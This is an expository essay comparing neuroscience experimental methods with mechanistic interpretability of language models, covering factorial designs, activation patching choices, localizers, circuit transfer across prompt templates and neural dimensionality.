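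Here are three invented regions, all with b0 = 10 and bB = 6:

| Region | Color, looking | Object, looking | Color, naming | Object, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bA = 7, bAB = 0 | 10 | 17 | 16 | 23 |
| bA = 4, bAB = 3 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| bA = 0, bAB = 7 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 23 |

A researcher who scans people only while they name things gets 16 and 23 in every row, and would conclude that all three regions respond equally to objects. But the last region responds to objects only when the person is naming them.

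Scanning all four combinations reveals the difference. This is a factorial design, which pairs every level of one factor with every level of the other. The interaction is the effect of an object during naming minus its effect during looking. For the middle region, that is (23 − 16) − (14 − 10) = 3. An object's effect there is 7 during naming and 4 during looking, so the design shows that the effect depends on the setting but doesn't recover one true "effect of objects" for that region.

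Researchers used the same calculation to distinguish substitutes from partners when they ablated two parts of a network. Friston and Price also connect it to lesions in brains. Two of their patients had damage to one of two possible reading pathways, and both could still read. A third had damage to both and read poorly. Three patients are very little evidence, but without the third there would have been no sign that either pathway mattered.

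### The corrupted prompt as a control condition

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defines a network's behavior on a task as its score on a clean prompt minus its score on a corrupted one. For example, the clean prompt might be "The book on the table" and the corrupted one "The books on the table", and the score might be the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.

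Patching between these prompts misses whatever the network does identically for both, such as predicting that a verb should come next or identifying that "table" isn't the subject. The comparison therefore identifies a circuit for the subject's number, which is narrower than the name "subject-verb agreement" suggests.

Patching has an advantage over a brain scan here, because a difference in a component's activity counts only if it changes the score. But the result can still depend on interactions between components. Let A be 1 if a head has its value from the clean prompt and 0 if its value comes from the corrupted prompt, and let B describe the rest of the network in the same way. Wang and colleagues started with a clean run and corrupted one head, so the score fell by bA plus the interaction, bAB. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023)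 started with a corrupted run and restored one head, so the score rose by bA alone.

With the numbers from the middle row of the table, the same head would contribute 7 points in one direction and 4 in the other. Redundancy makes the discrepancy larger. If either of two heads is enough for the task, corrupting one of them in a clean run has no effect, while restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the whole answer. Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction and left the comparison to future work. A researcher can estimate the interaction by patching in both directions, which takes a few extra runs.

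### Changing the names or changing their order

The choice of corrupted prompt matters even when the direction of patching stays the same. Take the clean IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and two ways to alter it:

- New names: "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"
- New order: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

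In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. Suppose they do this with a positional signal that means "skip the second name". With the new names, the repeated name is still the second one, so the signal is the same in both prompts and patching it changes nothing. But the Name Movers now output "Anna", and patching that output into the clean run lowers the score for "Mary". Comparing these two prompts therefore reveals the copying step but not the step that selects a position.

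Changing the order of the names has the opposite effect. The answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so the Name Movers' output is much the same and patching it does little. But the repeated name now comes first, so a patched inhibition head would carry the signal "skip the first name" into the clean run. The first name there is Mary, so the network should shift towards "John".

If the inhibition heads instead passed on the name, as in "skip John", patching them between the two orders would have no effect. The pair can therefore help determine what kind of signal the heads send. However, it would be useless for computing faithfulness in the usual way, which divides by the difference between the network's scores on the two prompts, because that difference is close to zero.

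### How much the corruption and the score matter

Zhang and Nanda ran a related comparison on GPT-2 small, although they changed only the names and not their order. They used 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect. In one version, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made Mary the repeated name. In another, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the second "John". In a third, they replaced the two names in the first clause with unrelated ones and left the later "John" in place.

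| Corruption | Score | Name Movers found | S-Inhibition Heads found | Negative Name Movers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise on second "John" | Probability of "Mary" | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| New names in first clause | Logit difference | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
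| New names in first clause | Probability of "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

A researcher who used only the first corruption would miss most of the heads that write the answer, and one who used only new names in the first clause would miss every head that selects which name to write. The selecting heads are probably missed because a restored inhibition head can direct the Name Movers to the right position, but Mary's name is no longer there to copy.

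The choice of score also affects which heads are detected, because a probability can't fall below zero. When the second "John" became "Mary", the network gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected, and one of the Negative Name Movers was missed because it lowered it by only 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither negative head was detected. They detected both with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

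The logit difference is itself a subtraction, Mary's logit minus John's, so the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, because such a head doesn't help to choose between the names. That's reasonable if choosing is the whole task, but an explanation of how the network finishes the sentence should include the head, since without it the network might not produce a name at all.

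Noise seems to cause a different problem, by disrupting the network's normal operation. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave it 26% and the other name 21%. Restoring the inhibition heads brought the logit difference back to only 0.49 after noise, compared with 1.04 after a name swap. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise puts the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

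These choices have affected claims about where models store facts. Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower in its early to middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another, such as a different landmark, instead of adding noise, the peak in those layers was two to five times lower. Measuring the effect by logit difference instead of probability also moved much of it from the last subject token to the middle ones. The opposite happened with addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

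Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise, measuring effects with the logit difference, and corrupting different tokens in turn. The last recommendation seems the most useful, because no single corruption can reveal every step. Hu and colleagues cite the sensitivity of results to these choices as a reason to treat the measurement method as part of the evidence for a mechanism.

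### Brain localizers in language models

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a functional localizer, a short extra scan that compares two conditions, in this case reading sentences and reading strings of made-up words. The language areas are those that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of contrast to 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 made-up words.

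Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each transformer block. A version of Llama 3 with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block has 131,072 such units. They ranked the units by how reliably each one responded more strongly to sentences, and called the top 1% (about 1,310 in this version) the model's language network.

Ablating these units severely impaired 10 models. After "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with the same number of random units ablated, it still produced the usual "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating even the top 0.125% of units had a large effect on language benchmarks (a standardized effect size of 0.8, against 0.1 for random units). Performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether it expresses a positive sentiment than on two tests of inference between sentences.

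This is good evidence that the contrast finds units that matter, but weaker evidence that those units are specific to language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't find such a dissociation in the models, because a model without its language units can't understand a question on any subject. The random control is also weak because it matches the number of ablated units but not the usual size of their activations. Removing unusually large values from the residual stream might ruin a model whatever those values represent.

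The researchers also tried two other localizers, this time on ten instruction-tuned models. They looked for units for demanding thought by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems, then ablated the top 1% and tested the models on math questions at five levels of difficulty. If these units serve demanding thought, ablating them should hurt performance more on harder questions, but this happened in only three models. To find units for reasoning about minds, the researchers compared stories about a person with a false belief and stories about a photograph, map or sign that has become outdated. Both kinds of story involve a wrong picture of the world, but only the first involves a mind. Four models showed the expected specialization.

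These weaker results don't show that the other models lack such units. The belief localizer had only ten stories per condition, and AlKhamissi and colleagues tested each ability on a single benchmark. They also averaged the activations over all tokens for these two localizers but used the final token for language. The method may partly explain why the results were consistent for language and patchy elsewhere.

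### What a contrast can show

Sentences and non-word strings differ in grammar, meaning, the familiarity of the words, and how easy it is to predict what comes next. Predictability is a particular concern for language models because they are trained largely to predict the next token. *An information theory account of cognitive control* raises the same concern about brain scans. It notes that researchers hardly ever measure how much information each condition contains, so a difference in activity may reflect the amount of information rather than the process they meant to study.

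A contrast on its own therefore shows only that a part responds differently to two conditions. To support the further claim that certain brain areas specialize in language, researchers tested those areas on other tasks. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) cites several studies in which the areas found with this contrast were engaged in language but not in other functions. However, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) mentions critics who think this account relies too heavily on selectivity in brain scans.

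Researchers can also compare conditions that are more alike. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies the method of AlKhamissi and colleagues to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which differ far less than a sentence and a string of non-words. The results of such a comparison are easier to interpret, but researchers still can't tell from them whether units respond to grammar itself or to how rare ungrammatical sentences are in the training text.

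Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, argue against using a separate localizer scan because it assumes that a region's preference is the same in every context. A scan that finds face areas during a memory task may engage different regions from the main experiment. They would build the localizer into a factorial design, so that researchers can see whether the preference for faces changes with the task. Rebecca Saxe and her colleagues, whose defense of localizers prompted the commentary, had already objected that adding conditions leaves fewer observations for the ones that matter. This is a serious problem in a scanner, but it hardly applies to a language model.

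After running their localizer, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the models on a factorial set that crossed real words with grammatical structure. It contained new sentences, real words in scrambled order, strings of non-words, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but use made-up content words, as in "the bonter melivered the perlen". The language units responded most strongly to ordinary sentences, as the brain's language areas do, while random units showed a different pattern. This makes it less likely that the language units merely detect real words, since the scrambled sentences contain those too.

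### Factorial sets of prompts

Crossing factors can also separate the two steps in the IOI task. The prompts need only two names, with either name first in the opening clause and either one repeated:

| Names in the prompt | Right answer | Position of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Second |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | First |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | First |
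| John and Mary … Mary | John | Second |

The right answer depends only on which name comes last, so a head that copies the answer will show an effect of the final name, whatever the order of names in the opening clause. The position of the repeated name depends on the combination of that order and the final name, so a head that signals a position will show an interaction between the two but no average effect of either.

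The first and third rows differ only in the final name, which is the swap Zhang and Nanda used for most of their IOI experiments. This swap changes both the answer and its position, so, as they observe, patching between these prompts could trace either the answer's value or its position. Comparing all four rows can distinguish the two.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second factor to address a confound. It compares how models process hierarchical grammars, whose rules depend on the structure of phrases, and artificial linear grammars, whose rules depend on word position. The two seemed to rely on different neurons. But training text is full of hierarchical sentences and contains almost no linear ones, so the difference might have reflected familiarity instead of grammar. The researchers therefore replaced every word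 in both kinds of sentence with a made-up one, which made all the sentences unfamiliar. They still found mechanisms selective for hierarchical structure, so familiarity alone couldn't explain the difference.

An interaction can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models, ablated each group, and measured the damage to both languages. The interaction was positive in all 17, meaning that ablation hurt the targeted language more overall. But the interaction is the sum of the two groups' selectivities, so one selective group can make it positive on its own. For example, if ablating the Chinese neurons does 0.9 damage to Chinese and 0.3 to English, and ablating the English neurons does 0.5 to each, the interaction is 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, even though the English neurons aren't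 selective. In 12 of the 17 models, the selectivity of the English neurons couldn't be distinguished from zero. Scoring the neurons differently reversed the asymmetry between the languages.

Whether two heads interact can depend on the score. Suppose each head adds 2 to a logit difference that starts at −3. The logit difference is −3 with neither head working, −1 with one and 1 with both, so there is no interaction. If the network chooses between just two names, the probability of the right name is 5% with neither head, 27% with one and 73% with both. Measured this way, each head adds 22 percentage points on its own and 46 when the other is working. A researcher who measures probability would therefore find a large interaction between two heads that only add their outputs, and might conclude that they cooperate.

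Factorial prompts therefore let the researcher measure interactions instead of making an assumption about them. This answers the objection to pure insertion, as long as the researcher can justify the scale of the score and reports each effect separately as well as their sum. But it works only for the factors that the prompts vary. Ten factors with two levels each need 1,024 combinations, which is easy with a language model but not feasible with a person in a scanner. If all 1,024 prompts use the same sentence pattern, though, the researcher still won't know whether the pattern itself affects the circuit.

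## One task in many wordings

A sentence template in circuit research plays roughly the same role as an experimental protocol in neuroscience. The protocol specifies how long an animal is exposed to a stimulus, how long it then waits, and what counts as a response. Two laboratories can follow different protocols and still publish results about what they call the same ability. *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (Sullivan, 2009) argues that the laboratories can't simply assume they are studying the same mechanism.

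### Two laboratories and one kind of memory

Jacqueline Sullivan, a philosopher who has also worked in a neurobiology laboratory, uses the example of social recognition memory, the ability to recognize an individual one has met before. In 2000, Kogan and colleagues put a young mouse in an adult's cage for two minutes and returned it for another two minutes a day later. Normal adults spent less time investigating the young mouse the second time, but adults with unusually low levels of a protein called CREB investigated it for just as long. The researchers concluded that the adults with low CREB had not formed a lasting memory of the young mouse.

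In 2005, Richter and colleagues studied social recognition memory with a drug that blocks protein production. The first meeting lasted four minutes, and a day later the adult met the familiar mouse together with a new one. The mice also differed in strain and age from those in Kogan's experiment. Richter's adults had to tell two mice apart, while Kogan's only had to lose interest in a mouse they already knew.

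Sullivan points out that Richter's group attributed its disagreement with a third laboratory to differences in procedure, but didn't mention that its procedure also differed from that of Kogan's study, which had similar results. Similar results don't show that the same molecules produced them.

Another of her examples suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Neuroscientists can strengthen the connections between neurons by stimulating them electrically, an effect called long-term potentiation. One laboratory used three patterns of stimulation, ranging from 200 pulses in two rapid trains to 120 pulses in short bursts. Studies have found that changing the pattern changes how one of the signaling pathways involved responds.

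Sullivan is partly arguing against Carl Craver, who holds that findings from different fields fit together like tiles in a mosaic. She replies that someone first has to show that the laboratories are studying the same phenomenon. Her argument shows only that they might not be, since two protocols may well engage the same mechanism.

Sullivan doesn't expect the variety to disappear, because researchers have two conflicting aims. They simplify an experiment so that its result can decide between hypotheses, but each simplification takes it further from the ability they wanted to explain. Circuit researchers face the same trade-off. A single template keeps everything constant except the names, which gives a clear result about that template that may not apply to any other. But circuit researchers can extract the circuit they found with one template and run it by itself on another, which makes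 Sullivan's question much easier to test.

### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues first tested what happens when a dataset contains two mechanisms. They used simple sums, such as "10 + 50 =", and a task called entity binding, in which the model reads which boxes hold which objects, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and must then name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each task and another for an even mixture of the two, each containing the top 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B.

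| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for arithmetic. But the mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the separate circuits. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would see good scores on both tasks and have no reason to suspect that two mechanisms were involved.

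This can happen because attribution methods score each edge on each prompt and then average the scores. Suppose an edge scores 10 on every arithmetic prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average over an even mixture is 5, still far above that of an edge that scores 1 on every prompt. The circuit therefore includes the most important edges for each task.

Faithfulness then fails to reveal the mixture, because it measures only whether the circuit reproduces the model's score. On an arithmetic prompt, the edges for entity binding may do little, so including them doesn't make the circuit less faithful. The same circuit can therefore be faithful on both kinds of prompt even if the model uses a different mechanism for each.

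The edges of the mixed circuit support this explanation. Of these edges, 28% also occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are about the same size, the mixed one contains only about 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it scored just as well on arithmetic. The circuits evidently had many more edges than they needed, so even a limit on size didn't reveal the mixture.

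### Variants of the same task

Arithmetic and entity binding are clearly different tasks. It would be more worrying if a model used several mechanisms on an ordinary dataset for one task. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the complexity, for example by naming three people instead of two in an IOI sentence. Others changed the syntax, for example from active to passive, or replaced names with single letters.

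They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from another variant. If C_i is the circuit for variant i and D_j is the test set for variant j, the shortfall is

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts could explain. The comparison is between two circuits on the same prompts, so prompts that are hard for every circuit don't count as a failure.

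| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The rows combine results from up to three models: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Transfer worked in both directions for 15 of the other 35 pairs, still fewer than half.

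The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the reverse failed. The model might use different mechanisms for short and long sums, or a single mechanism with a part that does nothing on short sums, like the carry in the two-digit adder when it adds 1 and 2. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, because each circuit must lack something the other variant needs. Even these aren't conclusive, since rewording a prompt can also change what its corrupted partner removes.

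In entity binding, the circuit depends even on the position of the answer. When the prompt listed eight objects and their boxes, the Qwen circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Both transfer and overlap between circuits declined gradually as the positions got farther apart. The Jaccard index was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighboring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

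In general, though, overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. It was not much lower, at 0.45, for pairs that failed in both. Researchers therefore have to test a circuit on another wording to know whether it works there.

### Two groups of templates for subject and verb

Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one per variant. They ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in various templates, and compared the circuits at a size where they reproduced the model's behavior fairly well on average. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

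Low overlap between groups wouldn't prove much by itself, because researchers can find several faithful circuits even for one fixed dataset. The result is convincing because circuits within each group do overlap. If the search picked a more or less arbitrary circuit each time, the circuits for two prompts from the same template would differ as much as those for two prompts from different groups.

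Part of the variation in circuits does come from the search. When researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same templates, EAP-IG can return a noticeably different circuit. Wu and colleagues trace this partly to the way EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation. Their alternative, CEAP, takes the same steps from the corrupted to the clean input, but multiplies the slope at each step by the change in the activation during that step and adds the results.

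Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first step, where the slope is 0, and by 1 in the second, where the slope is 2. EAP-IG gives it (9 + 1) × (0 + 2) / 2 = 10. CEAP gives it 9 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. CEAP's answer is more sensible, because most of the rise happened where it had no effect on the score.

They compared the methods by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each template and measuring the overlap between the resulting circuits. The CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as the EAP-IG circuits or more, and were about equally faithful. So better scoring reduces the differences between samples. But Wu and colleagues were already using CEAP when they found the two groups, so it didn't remove the differences between templates.

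These differences also matter when changing a model's behavior through a circuit. In one case, Wu and colleagues used one prompt to find a circuit for encouraging plural verbs. When they patched that circuit on another prompt, the model favored singular verbs.

Wu and colleagues also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping this would force different templates to share a circuit. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been using the same few parts for more things. The researchers found no good evidence that the circuits for different templates had merged.

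They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is practically unlimited. But their results for GPT-2 small are more encouraging, since the circuits fell into two groups rather than one per template. If the circuits for new templates kept falling into existing groups, a short list of circuits might cover most of the task. Researchers could test this by adding templates and checking whether the number of groups levels off.

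### Animate and inanimate endings

A circuit can also look stable because every test of it used the same template. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models decide whether a sentence should end with a living or an inanimate thing. Every prompt had the form "The [noun] was [verb] by the". "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something inanimate. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

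They found circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in four models. Repeating the search with different samples of prompts gave nearly the same circuits, with Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1. They then tested the circuits on new sentences, on answers that were names instead of common nouns, and on both at once. The new sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar.

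| Model | Circuit, new sentences | Circuit, new answers | Circuit, both new | Full model, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

All figures are accuracies. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits generalize fairly well when only one thing changes, except in Qwen, but break down when both change. They call their circuits "task-relative causal subgraphs" and don't claim to have found *the* circuit for animacy.

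The BLiMP tests may be less informative than they look. An accuracy of 5% on a two-way choice is far worse than guessing, so the GPT-2 circuit must be strongly biased towards the inanimate names. The BLiMP sentences, such as "Amanda was respected by some", need an animate ending. A circuit that always chose animate answers would therefore score 100%, and one that always chose inanimate answers would score 0%, even though neither can tell the two kinds of sentence apart. A bias towards animate answers might also explain how the GPT-2 circuit reached 95% with common nouns, above the full model's 85%.

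The test with new answers and the original sentences is more trustworthy, because it includes sentences of both kinds, and the circuits did reasonably well on it. Punzo and colleagues also searched for new circuits in this setting, and these had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 to 0.7 with the originals. Changing the kind of answer therefore replaced a good part of the circuit but left much of it in place.

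### An IOI circuit that beats its own model

An earlier study of the IOI circuit, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict these findings. It tested the circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts where the supposed algorithm shouldn't work. One variant, DoubleIO, adds "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that drops repeated names has no name left to output. Another variant, TripleIO, mentions Mary three times.

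| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on the new prompts, as expected. The circuit's score barely changed, and on TripleIO it was more than twice the score of the model the circuit was meant to explain.

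The cause turned out to be the ablation. The original circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from any other word. Testing the circuit alone therefore blocks the signal that "Mary" is repeated too. The heads receive only the signal that "John" is repeated and suppress that name, so the ablation itself leads the circuit to the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues found circuits with the same 26 heads on the new prompts. They only had to add 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, so that the other repeated names could reach those heads. This gives edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers started from the old circuit and added paths to it. But they also repeated the original path patching on the new prompts and found no important heads outside the circuit.

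Their results are compatible with the failed IOI transfers, because Rai and colleagues used different variants and tested whether a circuit's edges were enough to reproduce the model's score. A model can keep using the same heads while changing which words feed into them. Comparing heads would then show reuse, while running the old edges on the new prompts might show a failed transfer.

The transfer test also misses some failures, because it counts a failure only when the transferred circuit scores too low. The original IOI circuit scored 2.59 on TripleIO, while the circuit made for TripleIO scored about 0.78. By that rule the original would have transferred perfectly, although it was doing something the model doesn't do. Some of the 43 two-way transfers could in principle be similar cases, and a limit on how far a score may exceed 1 would catch them.

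### Grouping prompts by what the model does with them

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, researchers can sort the prompts before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues score every edge on each prompt and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's set into 20 numbers, group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and then find a circuit for each group. The algorithm is not given the task or variant that a prompt came from.

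The method risks circularity because it groups prompts by their edge scores and then builds the circuits from edge scores. The groups will therefore tend to have different circuits even if the model uses the same mechanism for all of them. To check for this, the researchers tested each circuit on prompts that had not been used to find it, and compared the results with those from randomly chosen groups.

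The method passed this test for clearly different tasks. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2, every group contained only one of the two tasks, and the circuits for one task hardly worked on the other. Random groups did not show this pattern. However, the number of groups does not equal the number of mechanisms. The algorithm made seven groups, three of them for sequence completion, even though circuits for that task transferred between all its variants.

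Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly kept the variants apart, and in four cases the circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For all the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups, because the method otherwise made too many. Someone starting with an unsorted dataset wouldn't know that number. Rai and colleagues sensibly treat the groups as hypotheses.

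### The template as the unit

Another response is to describe circuits for templates instead of tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this proposal to Gabriel Franco and colleagues, who also found in 2026 that the circuit for IOI depends on the template.

This avoids the circularity, because a researcher can identify a template without knowing anything about the model. But it may draw the boundaries in the wrong places. Wu and colleagues found many templates whose circuits overlapped substantially, so treating each template as a separate task would divide cases that the model handles with many of the same components. The opposite problem occurs in entity binding, where questions about the first and eighth objects can use exactly the same sentence pattern, yet the circuit for one does badly on the other. Most ordinary text also has no template, so it isn't clear what we could learn from a template's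 circuit about a model in normal use.

### A task defined by its circuit

Wu and colleagues prefer to drop the assumption that each thing people call a task has one circuit. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, so that the boundaries between tasks depend on the model's circuits.

Taken literally, the definition makes "each task has one circuit" true whatever the experiments show, because two prompts that use different circuits count as different tasks. To make this a testable claim about the model, researchers would have to decide in advance how to find a circuit and how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. They could then predict from a new prompt's wording which group it belongs to, and check whether that group's circuit works on it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a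 circuit.

Even a fixed standard of similarity may not produce clean groups. In entity binding, if a Jaccard index of 0.6 counts as the same circuit, each of the eight positions shares a circuit with its neighbors, but the first and eighth have different circuits. Any boundary between them would be arbitrary. Rai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding, where earlier work had identified a single circuit. If the balance between these mechanisms shifts with position, one would expect the circuit to change gradually.

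Sequence completion is the best evidence against giving up on task circuits altogether. In this task, the model is given a repeated sequence and has to continue it, which is what induction heads do. Circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, three in each of the three models, which also shows that some circuits can pass the transfer test. But the nine pairs come from only three variants, which differ in the length of the repeated pattern, and the task leaves little room for rewording because it works with almost any tokens. Comparing repeated digits, repeated names and repeated phrases in ordinary prose would be a harder test of whether the model has one circuit for the task.

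## How simple tasks make neural activity look simple

A narrow task can affect both which parts of a system a researcher finds and how complicated the system looks. When neuroscientists record from hundreds of neurons during a task, they can usually summarize most of the activity with a small number of patterns. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 20 such experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. In each experiment, at most 12 patterns captured a large part of the variation, even when researchers had recorded from more than 600 neurons.

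Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed that activity in these brain areas looks simple because the tasks are simple, rather than because of what the areas do. When an animal repeats a few movements, its brain enters only a limited range of states, however many neurons the researchers record.

### Counting dimensions

The activity of 100 neurons at one moment is a list of 100 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with 100 axes. As the activity changes, the point moves. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the point's position varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variances along these directions are called eigenvalues, written μ₁, μ₂, ….

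Gao and colleagues define the dimension of the activity as the participation ratio of these eigenvalues:

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

If three directions have a variance of 4 each and the rest have none, D = 12² / (16 + 16 + 16) = 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, D = 12² / (100 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance. For many sets of eigenvalues, D is close to the number of directions needed to capture 80% of the variance.

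The ratio counts straight directions, so it can give a curved surface a higher dimension than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. An essay in The Transmitter compares this to a printed article folded into a paper crane, which takes up three dimensions even though the sheet has only two.

### A ceiling for reaching movements

Suppose a monkey reaches for a target and the movement takes 600 milliseconds. The activity in its motor cortex changes gradually. If the pattern takes about 126 milliseconds to become appreciably different, only four or five distinct patterns can occur during the reach.

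The same reasoning applies to the direction of the reach, since similar directions produce similar activity. Gao and colleagues combine the two into a quantity they call neural task complexity (NTC). For a task with K variables,

NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_K)

Each L is the range of a task variable, and each λ is the distance along that variable over which the activity stays similar. The constant C is (2/π)^(K/2) in their examples. They prove that the dimension of the trial-averaged activity can't exceed the smaller of the NTC and the number of recorded neurons.

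They tested this on recordings from two monkeys that reached in eight directions. For monkey H, the activity stayed similar over 126 milliseconds and over 1.82 radians (about 104 degrees). A full circle is 6.28 radians, so

NTC = (2/π) × (600 / 126) × (6.28 / 1.82) = 0.637 × 4.76 × 3.45 ≈ 10.5

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Time over which activity stays similar | 126 ms | 146 ms |
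| Angle over which activity stays similar | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimension | 7.1 | 4.6 |

If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in monkey H's motor cortex would still give a dimension of at most 10.5. Consistent with this, discarding two thirds of the recorded neurons left the dimension almost unchanged, while analyzing shorter stretches of the movement lowered it.

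Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity is about as complex as the task and its own smoothness allow. This is slightly overstated, because monkey G's activity reached only 53% of that limit. But the limit does explain most of the gap between 109 neurons and 7 dimensions.

A researcher who wants richer activity therefore needs a harder task. For reaches to any point on a sphere around the shoulder, Gao and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 25. (They let both angles run through a full circle, which covers the sphere twice. With half a circle for one of them, the estimate drops to about 13.)

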